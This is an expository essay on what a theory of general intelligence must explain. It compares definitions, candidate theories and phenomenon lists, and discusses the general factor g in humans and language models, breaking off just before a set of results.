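# The phenomena a theory of general intelligence must explain

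## What general intelligence is and what it means to explain it

General intelligence is one system's ability to learn and perform a wide range of tasks, including tasks that neither evolution nor a designer prepared it for. People have it to a considerable degree, since the same person can learn to cook, keep accounts, drive and calm an angry colleague. A pocket calculator lacks it, however fast it multiplies. Psychologists have tested for general intelligence since the early twentieth century, and computer scientists have tried to build it since the middle of that century, but neither group has settled on a theory of how it works. Such a theory would explain how a system with limited time, memory and knowledge can learn, generalise, adapt, pursue goals and plan, all with the same equipment.

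*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) looks for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence have in common. Nearly all describe an individual dealing with an environment. Most imply a goal at which the individual can succeed or fail, and most stress learning, which would be pointless if the environment held no surprises. Legg and Hutter, both computer scientists, summarize these features by defining intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and they also give the definition a mathematical form. An agent is anything that perceives and acts, and an environment is whatever it has to deal with, including a page of puzzles. Legg and Hutter deliberately leave out any list of required abilities. Reasoning and planning matter because they help an agent reach its goals, and a machine might reach the same goals through abilities that people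 lack.

Researchers disagree about how wide a range of problems a general intelligence must handle. According to Wang (2007), *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field with updates up to 2026, some mean every problem that humans can solve, and others mean every problem that a computer could solve in principle. Wang's own project aims at a system that can try any problem it can represent, with no guarantee of success. No serious researcher means a system that is equally good at everything. Goertzel and Monroe point out in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* that anything with finite resources will do some things better than others, and that people think far better in three dimensions than they would in seventeen. Generality therefore comes in degrees, and a theory of general intelligence needs to explain breadth.

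### Skill and the capacity to acquire it

Having a skill is different from being able to acquire new ones. A program that beats every human at chess but can never learn draughts has a skill without that ability, which a person shows by learning to play decent draughts in an afternoon. People can also have more of one than the other. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The adult does almost everything better, while the child knows little but adapts quickly, so the answer depends on whether the question is about skill or the ability to acquire it.

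Legg and Hutter's answer is that intelligence lies in how quickly a system learns and adapts within the limits that the problem sets. A system that solves a hard problem at once may only be drawing on past experience with similar problems, and one that solves it eventually may only have tried possibilities until one worked.

Most standard intelligence tests measure this only indirectly. They are static, meaning that they pose one-off problems, and a person with great capacity but little schooling may do badly on them. A dynamic test presents a series of problems, gives feedback after each attempt, and measures the improvement. Dynamic tests are expensive to give to people and leave more room for the tester's bias, but a program can administer them to machines.

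### Doing something and explaining it

A child can catch a ball without being able to explain how they account for gravity, air resistance and the ball's motion. Current artificial intelligence (AI) likewise exhibits abilities without explaining them. A large language model is an artificial neural network, made of simple units with billions of adjustable connections. Developers train it to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing, then use reinforcement learning to make outputs that earn a high score more likely. In late 2026 the strongest models, working as agents that operate software over many steps, often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades.

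It is much less clear why this training produces these abilities. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, but even they write that no unified framework yet explains why or how trained networks perform as they do. The main obstacle is that a network's parts interact in too many ways. Secrecy is a lesser obstacle, since a researcher with access to a network can record every connection and every change to it during training. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theoretical work on language models, lists in-context learning among the phenomena that are hard to explain with existing theory. In-context learning occurs when a trained model uses material in its input to improve at a task, with no change to its connections.

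According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), statistical learning theory partly explains why networks often generalise better with more data, although its mathematical bounds are loose. The paper also observes that the success of scale alone has weakened the demand for explanations. Engineers have built things before they had a theory of them in other fields too. Steam engines ran before thermodynamics existed, and people built aeroplanes by trial and error before aerodynamics matured and explained how both aeroplanes and birds fly. Building something can prompt a theory but does not supply one. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) call the belief that it does "makeism".

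Part of their case is that behaviour underdetermines mechanism. A phenomenon is a regularity in what intelligent systems do; a mechanism is whatever produces it. Suppose two pupils can both multiply correctly. One uses long multiplication, and the other adds the number to itself over and over. Their answers match, so the phenomenon is the same, and no list of correct answers will reveal which pupil used which method. A stopwatch might. The adder needs about twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12, whereas the other pupil, who works digit by digit, needs about the same time for both. The example is a homely version of one in van Rooij and Baggio (2021), in *Theory Before the Test*, who use it to argue that psychologists should explain capacities, such as multiplying, and treat side effects, such as the timing, as evidence about how the capacity works. (Van Rooij and colleagues also argue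 that building a human-like mind by machine learning is computationally infeasible. That is a far more contentious claim, and the point about mechanisms does not need it.)

A theory also differs from a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark can show that a system solves unfamiliar puzzles but not why, just as a thermometer can detect a fever but not its cause. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring proposed that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. That defines intelligence by its measurement and doesn't explain what produces the scores. Benchmarks still matter to theories because they supply much of the evidence that a phenomenon exists. But a single score is only a piece of data. *Productive Explanation* (van Dongen, van Bork and colleagues, 2025) uses "phenomenon" to mean a stable pattern that holds beyond any one data set, and a theory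 has to explain that pattern.

### What an explanation should do

A theory can predict accurately without explaining what it predicts. Van Dongen and colleagues give the example of golf and expensive cars. Knowing that someone plays golf helps predict what they drive, but golf doesn't explain the car, because income explains both. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) makes the same point about models that predict behaviour well without describing anything about what produces it.

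A good explanation derives the phenomenon from a few assumptions, specifies where the pattern will fail, and rules something out. To check the first requirement, van Dongen and colleagues write the theory as a formal model, describe the phenomenon as a statistical pattern, and test whether the model produces the pattern. They tried this on a well-known theory that self-control draws on a limited supply of willpower, which runs down with use. In the original experiment, people who had to eat radishes while sitting near a plate of cookies later gave up on unsolvable puzzles in less than half the time taken by people who could eat what they liked. The theory seems to explain this result, but it does not specify how fast willpower recovers, so van Dongen and colleagues had to choose a rate for their equations. At moderate or high rates, the difference between the groups became too small to detect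 in a simulated experiment with 100 people per group.

So the theory is compatible with the effect and, at many settings, with its absence. When large replications failed to find the effect, it was hard to tell whether these failures counted against the theory. Van Dongen and colleagues contrast this with general relativity, which implied a specific angle by which the sun bends starlight, so observers of the 1919 eclipse knew what the theory predicted.

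*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a better example from AI, which starts from a single fact, that language models learn by predicting text. This implies that a model should do better when the correct answer is common text than when it is rare, even in tasks where frequency ought to be irrelevant. Tests on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, supported this prediction. When asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. On a simple cipher, it decoded 51% of probable sentences and 13% of improbable word sequences.

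Here one assumption explains the pattern and predicts where errors will cluster, and equal accuracy on 29 and 30 would have been evidence against it. The assumption explains GPT-4's errors better than its abilities, since it leaves open how a text predictor learns to count at all. Newer models have also had much more reinforcement learning, so anyone applying the argument to them would have to account for a second training objective.

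### Three levels of explanation

People who disagree about intelligence are often answering different questions. Researchers usually separate these questions using the levels of explanation proposed by the neuroscientist David Marr. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) complained that research on vision described the behaviour of cells and of people without explaining it, and distinguished four levels at which it might be explained. Most researchers now use a later version with three levels.

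Marr illustrated the three levels with a cash register. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why. The register adds because addition matches what shoppers expect of a bill, for instance that the order of the items should not change the total. The algorithmic level covers the procedure and the notation, such as adding decimal digits from the right and carrying. The implementation level covers the hardware, which could be gears, transistors or a child with a pencil. The levels constrain one another only loosely, since many procedures compute the same sum and many devices can run the same procedure.

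Confusing these levels of analysis leads to a lot of wasted argument. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) discusses DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games. Critics objected that it did not really know what a paddle or a ball was. This could mean that maximising the score is the wrong goal for a system meant to understand objects, or that DQN's neural network is the wrong kind of machinery for representing them. The first complaint concerns the computational level and the second the implementation level, and answering one does not answer the other.

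### The seven candidate theories

Seven accounts have a claim to explain general intelligence, or a large part of it:

- Universal artificial intelligence is Marcus Hutter's theory of an ideal agent, AIXI, which weighs every computable explanation of its experience by simplicity and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.
- Reward maximisation, which David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton put forward in 2021, is the view that intelligence and its component abilities arise from learning to maximise a reward signal, a running numerical score of success.
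- Active inference is the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that perception and action both reduce a bound on surprise, meaning roughly how improbable an agent's sensations are under its own model of the world.
- Cognitive architectures, such as John Anderson's ACT-R and the Soar of Allen Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, are theories of the fixed memories and processes of a mind, which researchers usually build as programs.
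- Pei Wang holds that intelligence is adaptation under insufficient knowledge and resources, the condition of a system that has finite capacity, works in real time and must stay open to tasks it did not expect.
- Prediction at scale, a view with many authors and no founding text, is the idea that training large networks to predict data, and then applying reinforcement learning, yields general ability.
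- François Chollet equates intelligence with skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much new skill a system gains for the prior knowledge and experience it uses.

Universal artificial intelligence and reward maximisation belong to the computational level because they specify what an intelligent system is trying to achieve, but not how. AIXI is the extreme case, since no computer could run it, and it serves as an ideal against which to compare real agents. Chollet's account also belongs to this level, since it defines what to measure. Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, regards it as a descendant of Legg and Hutter's account, because both equate generality with simplicity. Active inference also starts from a single quantity to minimise, but it is closer to the hardware level, and Wang groups it with the approaches modelled on the structure of the brain.

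Cognitive architectures work mainly at the algorithmic level. ACT-R, for example, has equations that predict whether and how fast a person will recall a fact, and researchers check its models against people doing the same task. Wang's theory defines the problem at the top level and provides a reasoning program, NARS, at the algorithmic level. In prediction at scale, developers choose the training objective and build the network, but training finds the algorithm and nobody writes it down. This is why Ku and colleagues want to study language models with the methods psychologists use on people.

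These placements are open to dispute, and Bennett rejects judging a mind as software at all. A program's success also depends on the body or hardware that runs it and on the environment, which determines what counts as success, so a claim about the program alone may be empty. Still, the levels make it easier to see which theories are rivals. Hutter and an ACT-R modeller could both be right, because their theories are at different levels. Hutter and Wang do disagree, because Hutter defines the ideal first and treats limited resources as a later complication, while Wang makes the limits part of what intelligence is. A theory confined to the top level can also explain less. For example, the rule that 24 times 12 is 288 explains why both pupils give that answer, but not why one of them takes so long to reach it.

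## Which phenomena belong on the list

Comparing the seven theories requires a list of the phenomena they should explain, but researchers do not agree on one. They have drawn up at least six since 1980, some to constrain theories of the human mind and others to guide the design of machines or measure their abilities. How strong a theory looks can depend on which list is used.

### Lists for theorists and designers

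Allen Newell, one of the creators of Soar, published a list of criteria for theories of the mind in 1980 and a slightly different version in 1990. He thought psychologists had lost sight of the whole mind by studying one narrow issue at a time, and he complained about theories of short-term memory in particular. Such a theory might predict exactly which words from a list people will remember in the laboratory, but imply that nobody can hold enough in mind to follow a story. Since people do follow stories, that theory would be wrong, however well it fit the experiment.

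Each version had 13 criteria, which the developers of ACT-R later condensed to 12 and used to grade their own theory. Nine concern what a mind achieves: it behaves flexibly, responds in real time, acts in ways that serve its needs, uses vast amounts of knowledge, copes with errors and surprises, combines different kinds of knowledge, uses language, is aware of itself, and learns. The other three constrain how it does so, by requiring that its capabilities can develop, its design can evolve, and a brain can run it.

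Newell took flexible behaviour to mean something close to computational universality, the ability to carry out any procedure that a computer could. People fall short of this because they forget things and make slips, but they can learn air-traffic control and computer programming, which they did not evolve to do.

Newell originally worded the criterion about combining knowledge as the use of symbols and abstractions. By symbols he meant internal codes that give one part of a mind access to knowledge stored in another. These codes are a mechanism, so any theory without them would fail automatically. The ACT-R developers reworded the criterion to describe the ability that symbols were supposed to provide, which people show when they draw an analogy or make an inference. A list of phenomena needs the same substitution throughout, or it will be biased towards whichever theory supplied its vocabulary.

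Other researchers wrote lists for people building machines. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, described a prototype and stressed that it should acquire a very wide range of knowledge and skills on its own. Pickett, Miner and Oates (2008), in *Essential Phenomena of General Intelligence*, wanted a set of phenomena for guiding a system's design, testing its generality and finding its shortcomings. They emphasised learning autonomously, developing representations and not depending on any particular domain. They knew of few systems that addressed more than a handful of their phenomena and none that explained them all.

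Brenden Lake and colleagues argued in 2017 that a human-like learner must start with intuitive physics (a sense of how objects behave), intuitive psychology (a sense of what other people want and believe) and the capacity to build new ideas out of familiar parts (as summarised in Bakshi, *What General Intelligence Requires*, 2026).

### Lists for measuring machines

More recent lists respond to arguments about how close AI is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with many meanings. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of data on how scores on different mental tests correlate. One version of the map has 16 broad abilities.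 *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and built their list from the rest.

Hendrycks and colleagues list ten abilities. Three concern memory: working memory, and the storage and the retrieval of long-term memories. The other seven are speed, visual processing, auditory processing, on-the-spot reasoning, mathematics, general knowledge, and reading and writing. Each of the ten is worth up to 10 points, for a maximum of 100. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. It got 7 points for reasoning, while GPT-4 got none. Both models got zero for storing new long-term memories. These scores are out of date because models have improved a great deal, but the project page still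 listed nothing newer in August 2026.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting all ten scores because the total can be misleading. A system could score 90% and still be unable to store long-term memories, which they compare to amnesia. They also chose the weights. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), basing the list on an established theory prevents the list's proponents from redefining the abilities at will, but they still decide how to adapt human tests to machines and how to combine the results.

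Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, offer a broader list. They wrote it at Google DeepMind, and one of them is Shane Legg, whose 2007 definition with Hutter had avoided any such list. The new list has eight basic faculties:

- perception, which extracts information from the senses;
- generation, which produces outputs such as speech, text and movements;
- attention, which focuses limited resources on what matters;
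- learning, which acquires knowledge and skills;
- memory, which stores and retrieves information over time;
- reasoning, which draws valid conclusions;
- metacognition, which is a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes and its control over them;
- executive functions, such as planning, suppressing an impulse and switching between ways of thinking.

Two of the ten faculties, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that each require several of the basic ones. Burnell and colleagues define all ten by what a system can do and leave open how it does it.

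Burnell and colleagues also propose a way to evaluate systems. Testers would give a system many tasks for each faculty, keeping the answers private so that it could not have seen them in training, and independent auditors would check the tasks and results. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. Testers would then calculate the percentage of these adults the system outperforms on each faculty. If a system scored above the median on nine faculties and far below it on the tenth, these percentages would show a significant weakness that an average might hide. Burnell and colleagues illustrate this only with hypothetical systems, and they say that existing tests have large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

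They want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because outsiders often cannot separate the model from the software around it. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, in the standard setup and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. A profile of GPT-6 Astra would therefore need to specify which setup the testers used. Tools also affect tests of individual faculties. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory.

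### Requirements from law and economics

The longest list is also the least conventional. Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, asks what structural properties any general intelligence would need, and draws the answers from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. He ends up with 23 "constraints" in eight clusters:

- cognitive architecture: representing the world in concepts, allocating attention, causal reasoning, and curiosity;
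- identity and continuity: persisting over time, having a model of oneself, and keeping meanings stable;
- learning and knowledge: reasoning through narrative, correcting errors, building on earlier learning, and passing culture on;
- social systems: social intelligence and structured disagreement;
- institutional systems: institutional intelligence, interpretation, and coherence across a network;
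- economics and evolution: evolutionary dynamics, and handling the incentives of agents with private information;
- human foundations: embodiment, emotion, and forming one's own goals;
- environment and context: connecting symbols to the world, and planning over long periods.

Bakshi uses the list to argue that progress on one constraint will not produce progress on the others. He fully examines only six of the 23 through all four disciplines, and describes the other 17 as candidates that need further investigation.

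### What recurs

The table compares four of the lists. Parentheses mark something that a list includes only as part of a larger item.

| Phenomenon | Newell | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | Bakshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | learning | long-term memory storage | learning | layered learning, cultural transmission |
| Reasoning | combining knowledge | on-the-spot reasoning | reasoning, problem solving | causal reasoning |
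| Goals and planning | behaviour that serves needs | (planning) | (planning) | goal formation, time horizon |
| Coping with change and error | robustness to the unexpected | (adaptation to feedback) | (cognitive flexibility) | error correction |
| Language | natural language | reading and writing | (comprehension and production) | interpretation |
| Knowledge and memory | vast knowledge | general knowledge, memory retrieval | memory | – |
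| Attention and working memory | – | working memory | attention | attentional resource |
| Self-knowledge | self-awareness | – | metacognition | self-model |
| Other minds | – | (theory of mind) | social cognition | social intelligence |
| Speed | real-time operation | speed | a separate measure | – |
| Perception | – | visual and auditory processing | perception | – |
| Evolutionary origin | evolution | – | – | evolutionary dynamics |
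| Development | development | – | – | – |
| Curiosity | – | – | – | curiosity |
| Institutions and incentives | – | – | – | several items |

Learning, reasoning, planning, language and coping with change appear on all four lists, although the entries in a row are often only loosely similar. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, mostly use "learning" to mean retaining new information. Bakshi means something more demanding, in which new knowledge changes how a system understands what it already knew.

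The lists also describe different things. Newell was writing about the human mind, Lake and colleagues about learners that resemble humans, and Hendrycks and colleagues about AI that matches a human adult. Voss, Pickett and colleagues, and Bakshi aim to describe any general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues draw their list of faculties from research on people but expect some of them to be irrelevant to machines. A requirement for being human-like may therefore not be a requirement for general intelligence, so even an item on every list needs a further argument that general intelligence requires it.

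### Four tests for admission

Bakshi offers a way to make that argument. He started with 30 candidates and put each through four tests:

- Necessity: any general intelligence would require the property, and it is not just something that humans happen to have.
- Independence: the property does not follow from another entry on the list.
- Level specificity: the property operates at a level of description that no other entry captures.
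- Evidential support: at least two independent research traditions back it.

Bakshi merges a candidate that fails on independence or level into a more fundamental one. For instance, disagreement and adversarial reasoning became "structured disagreement". His levels are those of whole sciences, such as evolutionary biology and economics, not Marr's three levels within one system. His third test, on level, cannot be as strict as it sounds, because causal reasoning, curiosity and the self-model all operate at his computational level and all stay on the list. In practice, it seems to merge much the same candidates as the second test.

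Real-time response is a good test case because the lists differ so much on it. Newell included it, Burnell and colleagues treat it as a measure of performance rather than as one of their ten faculties, and Bakshi does not list it.

General intelligence requires some capacity to respond in time, although Bakshi's own definition seems to count against this. He takes general intelligence to be the capacity to acquire and use competence in any domain "given sufficient time and information", so a system that took a century over each answer might still qualify. Such a system would fail at any task with a deadline. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which has to identify hazards quickly as well as correctly. A system that always responds too late cannot drive, and the same goes for conversation, emergency medicine and most sports. It does not have to match human speed,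 which is what Newell meant by real time.

(Wang, who builds real time into his own definition, would disagree. The necessity test cannot settle that dispute, since its result depends on the definition that someone feeds into it.)

It is harder to show that real-time response is independent of the other abilities. Part of a system's speed comes from its hardware and network connection. This part does not follow from the other abilities, since a faster chip speeds up a program without changing its knowledge, but it also reveals little about how the program reasons. The rest depends on which strategies the system tries, how readily it finds relevant knowledge, and when it settles for a good enough answer. This second part overlaps heavily with Bakshi's entry on attention, which concerns the allocation of limited resources, and operates at the same level. Real-time response therefore fails the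 second and third tests.

Real-time response passes the fourth test. Psychologists who study mental tests have long measured processing speed, and Newell arrived at a similar requirement by asking what a mind needs to function. By Bakshi's rules, then, real-time response should be merged into the broader phenomenon of thinking well with limited time, memory and computation.

### Humans as the only example

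The necessity test is important because humans are the only undisputed example of general intelligence, so a list based on them could include accidents of human biology or history. Similarly, someone who had only seen birds fly might list feathers as a requirement for flight.

Hendrycks and colleagues divide memory into working memory, long-term storage and long-term retrieval, which together make up 30% of their general intelligence score. Burnell and colleagues point out that short-term and long-term memory are mechanisms of the human brain and may not be relevant to AI, so they ask only how well a system keeps track of information over time. If they are right, that 30% depends on a division that may not apply to machines.

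One reply is to accept the limitation. Hendrycks and colleagues in effect do this, since they set out to measure human-level AI and humans are the obvious standard for that. This is reasonable for a test, but it doesn't help a theory meant to cover every general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues instead describe their list as a starting point that they expect to revise. They note that artificial systems already have abilities that people lack, such as perceiving with lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

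Bakshi gives the most ambitious reply. He says that anyone working on this question has to work from a sample of one, and that the necessity test separates what any general intelligence requires from what humans merely exhibit. But researchers have to apply the test by argument, with no second example to check the answer against, and Bakshi seems to apply it generously. Under evolutionary dynamics, one of his entries, he attributes the robustness of human cognition to selection rather than design. But an exact physical copy of an adult human would presumably be just as intelligent as the original despite having no evolutionary history, so evolution may explain how people became intelligent without being something that intelligence requires.

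The safest response is to prefer phenomena that follow from having a wide range of tasks and limited resources. Any agent in that situation has to learn, because it will meet problems that nobody prepared it for, and has to adapt, because its surroundings will change. This reasoning would apply equally to a person, a machine or an alien. The case for including language or emotion is weaker, because the main evidence is that people have them.

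### The case against checklists

Even a list with the right items could misrepresent intelligence by treating it as a sum of separate parts. Reynolds (2025) makes this criticism of Hendrycks and colleagues in *From Checklists to Clusters*. He thinks intelligence is a homeostatic property cluster, a term from the philosophy of science for properties that tend to occur together because causal mechanisms link them. Biological species are the standard example. Tigers share many features because they interbreed and have common ancestors, but an animal can lack one of those features and still be a tiger. Reynolds suggests that brain development and deliberate strategies similarly link a person's cognitive abilities. For example, someone whose working memory suffers under stress may compensate by relying more on what they already know.

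He concludes that abilities should not all have equal weight, because some matter more than others. A slow system can still learn and reason, but one that cannot retain anything cannot build on its experience. He also concludes that a single test cannot show whether an ability lasts. If a model scores 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, the first score measured something temporary.

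The argument about weights is sound in principle, but Reynolds's example weights don't achieve what he wants. He bases them largely on how strongly each ability is associated with overall performance in people. Reasoning gets 14%, speed gets 6%, and long-term memory storage gets only 7%, down from 10%. Applying these weights to the published scores raises GPT-5 from 57% to about 64%, even though it completely lacks long-term memory storage, the ability whose absence he finds most damaging. Human data are a poor guide here because nearly everyone who takes these tests can form new memories, so we can learn little from their scores about what happens to a mind that can't.

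His second conclusion is more convincing. Reynolds proposes checking whether a system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses stays the same when the testing conditions change, whether it retains what someone taught it in an earlier session, and whether it makes fewer mistakes over repeated attempts. The first check is flawed because it correlates the old and new profiles, so a system that lost half its score on every ability would appear perfectly stable. The other two directly measure forms of learning that a one-off test misses.

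Reynolds also asks why the abilities occur together. A checklist can't explain this, because it can include both reasoning and memory without showing why people who are good at one tend to be good at the other. That tendency is itself a phenomenon that a theory of general intelligence should explain.

### The phenomena a theory should explain

Some items can come off the list because they are results of general intelligence. Mathematics and reading are skills that people acquire through schooling, so a theory that explains how a system learns new skills does not need a separate explanation for each. Perception matters to any agent, but which senses it needs depends on its environment. Seven phenomena have a stronger claim:

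- *Abilities rise together and come apart.* This is the most direct evidence on whether general intelligence is one thing or many.
- *Learning from experience.* It is on all the lists, and no designer could supply in advance everything that a general system will need to know.
- *Solving unfamiliar tasks by forming and combining concepts.* Without this, a system could have a huge store of skills and still fail at anything new.
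- *Adapting as the world changes.* Knowledge goes out of date, and a system has to update it without losing what remains true.
- *Pursuing goals.* Success and failure make sense only in relation to a goal, and the theories disagree about where goals come from.
- *Predicting, planning and exploring.* Planning recurs on the lists, and it requires some way to predict what actions will lead to. Curiosity appears as a separate item only on Bakshi's list, but an agent in a new environment has to find things out before it can plan well.
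- *Thinking with limited time, memory and computation.* Every physical system has these limits. Real-time response belongs here, along with attention and the part of metacognition that decides when to stop thinking.

It is harder to say whether bodies, language, social understanding and consciousness belong on the list. People have all four, and each has defenders who consider it necessary for general intelligence, but it is an open question whether a system could be generally intelligent without them.

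## Why abilities rise together and where they come apart

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little obvious in common. Someone with a large vocabulary is likely to be better than average at mentally rotating shapes and remembering strings of digits. When researchers tabulate the correlations between many mental tests, nearly all of them are positive, a pattern called the positive manifold. A correlation of 0 means that two sets of scores have no linear relationship, and 1 means that they have a perfect one. In people the average is about 0.45 to 0.50, so someone can still be excellent at mathematics and poor at spelling. Researchers have found similar patterns in mice, dogs and orangutans.

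AI models also have a positive manifold, and it is stronger than the one in humans. But they can perform at expert level on hard tasks and still fail at ones that most people find easy.

### From correlations to g

The general factor, g, is a single score that summarises the manifold. The simplest way to calculate it is principal component analysis. A researcher rescales each test so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, then finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person. The squared weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights alone could increase the variance without limit. This weighted sum is the first principal component, and its share of the total variance indicates how well one number can stand in for all the scores.

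Suppose there are K tests and every pair correlates at r. No test is special, so they all get the same weight, and the variance of the weighted sum works out at 1 + (K − 1)r. The total variance is K, because each test contributes 1. The first component's share is therefore:

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If five tests correlate at 0.875, the first component accounts for 4.5/5, or 90%, of the variance. With twelve tests correlating at 0.475, a typical human figure, it accounts for 52%, and human batteries usually give 40 to 60%. Even if K tests were unrelated, the first component would account for 1/K of the variance, which is 25% for a battery of four, so high shares from short batteries are less impressive than they look. When the correlations vary from pair to pair, the share is at least what the formula gives for their average.

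Factor analysis, which is closely related to this method, excludes the variance specific to each test, so its percentages tend to be lower. With either method, g summarizes the correlations between tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this summary is robust, since the general factors from independently built human test batteries correlate with one another at over 0.95. But that doesn't show that g measures a single thing in the head.

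### Four explanations of the manifold

Spearman thought g had a single cause, which he called mental energy. Later researchers proposed processing speed, working memory, brain size or the efficiency of neurons. If any of them is right, two people with the same g are good at tests for the same reason, and researchers should be able to find a biological or cognitive quantity that matches g. Many of the proposed quantities correlate with test scores, but researchers have not agreed that any of them is the single cause.

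Godfrey Thomson showed that the manifold does not require a single cause. Suppose the mind contains many small, independent processes and each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests will then share half their processes, and their scores will correlate at 0.5, even though none of the processes is general. On this sampling theory, complex tests should reflect g better than narrow ones, similar tests should correlate most, and brain damage should impair many abilities at once. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests reflect g strongly, and that repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards, while some seemingly unrelated tests correlate highly. They also pointed out that brain damage sometimes removes one specific ability and spares the rest.

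A third possibility is that abilities help one another grow. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed this theory, mutualism, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006). For example, a better short-term memory makes it easier to develop good strategies, and good strategies make short-term memory more efficient. They adapted equations that ecologists use for species that benefit one another:

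dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Cᵢ) + (aᵢxᵢ/Cᵢ) × Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, and aᵢ sets how fast it grows. Cᵢ is the level it would reach on its own, given constraints such as the size of the brain system involved. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. If no other ability helps, the second part of the equation is zero and ability i levels off at Cᵢ. With help, it levels off at xᵢ = Cᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, its own limit plus what the others contribute.

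Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each, drawing every limit independently. When they set all the M values to zero, so that no ability helped another grow, the final abilities were uncorrelated. When they set them to 0.05, the average ability levelled off at about 12 instead of 3, and the correlations were close to 0.5, because a few high limits raised all of a person's other abilities too. In another simulation, they set the M values to zero and made each person's limits correlate at 0.5, as they would if the limits depended on a common resource. The results looked almost the same, and a single factor fitted both sets of data well, so factor analysis can't distinguish a mind with a general capacity from one without it.

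Evidence about development can help distinguish mutualism from a single fixed capacity. In the mutualism model, a person's final abilities don't depend on where they started or how fast they grew, so infant tests should predict adult scores poorly. Nancy Bayley had already reported in 1949 that scores in the first three years of life had essentially no correlation with scores at 18. Mutualism also implies that children with larger vocabularies should later make greater gains in reasoning, and that children who reason better should make greater gains in vocabulary. A single fixed capacity would not produce that pattern by itself.

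In 2016, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway revised Thomson's idea with process overlap theory, which holds that some processes are used in many more tests than others. Nearly every test requires people to control their attention and hold information in mind, and also uses more specialised processes for words, numbers or shapes. The general processes act as a bottleneck, since a good vocabulary is little help to someone who loses track of the question. Tests that strain attention and working memory should therefore be the best measures of g. Correlations between tests should also be higher among low scorers, because the bottleneck limits them more often. Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel reported this pattern in 1989, although van der Maas and colleagues argue that mutualism can explain it too.

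### The manifold in AI models

Researchers have recently applied the same statistics to language models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They used 12 tests of everyday inference, mathematics, specialist knowledge and reading. Every correlation between tests was positive, averaging 0.73, and in a factor analysis the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. By the formula above, the first principal component of the same data would account for at least 75%.

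Part of the gap between models and people comes from the tests. Models don't get tired, so researchers can ask them hundreds of questions per test, and longer tests give more reliable scores and higher correlations. The average correlation fell to 0.63 on the six shortest tests. The battery was also narrow, with no tests of spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. But the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, so narrowness is probably not the whole explanation.

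A more serious problem is that companies keep improving their models, so newer ones tend to beat older ones at everything. This can inflate g, just as mixing 6-year-olds and 15-year-olds in one sample would. Larger models also tend to do better, and Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in models' scores is largely a proxy for size. When he removed the effect of size from scores on another leaderboard, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, about the human level. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with model size, measured by the number of adjustable connections.

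Krakauer tried removing the effect of time. He collected published scores for 39 models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks, although 58% of the possible scores were missing. For the 19 models with scores on five core benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance, and 77% after he subtracted the steady improvement over time. So some of the manifold reflects progress, but much of it remains when models are compared with others of their time. The remainder could still come from shared training data, since most models learn from similar internet text and neither adjustment corrects for that.

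Krakauer also thinks that the general factor has been weakening. He divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks:

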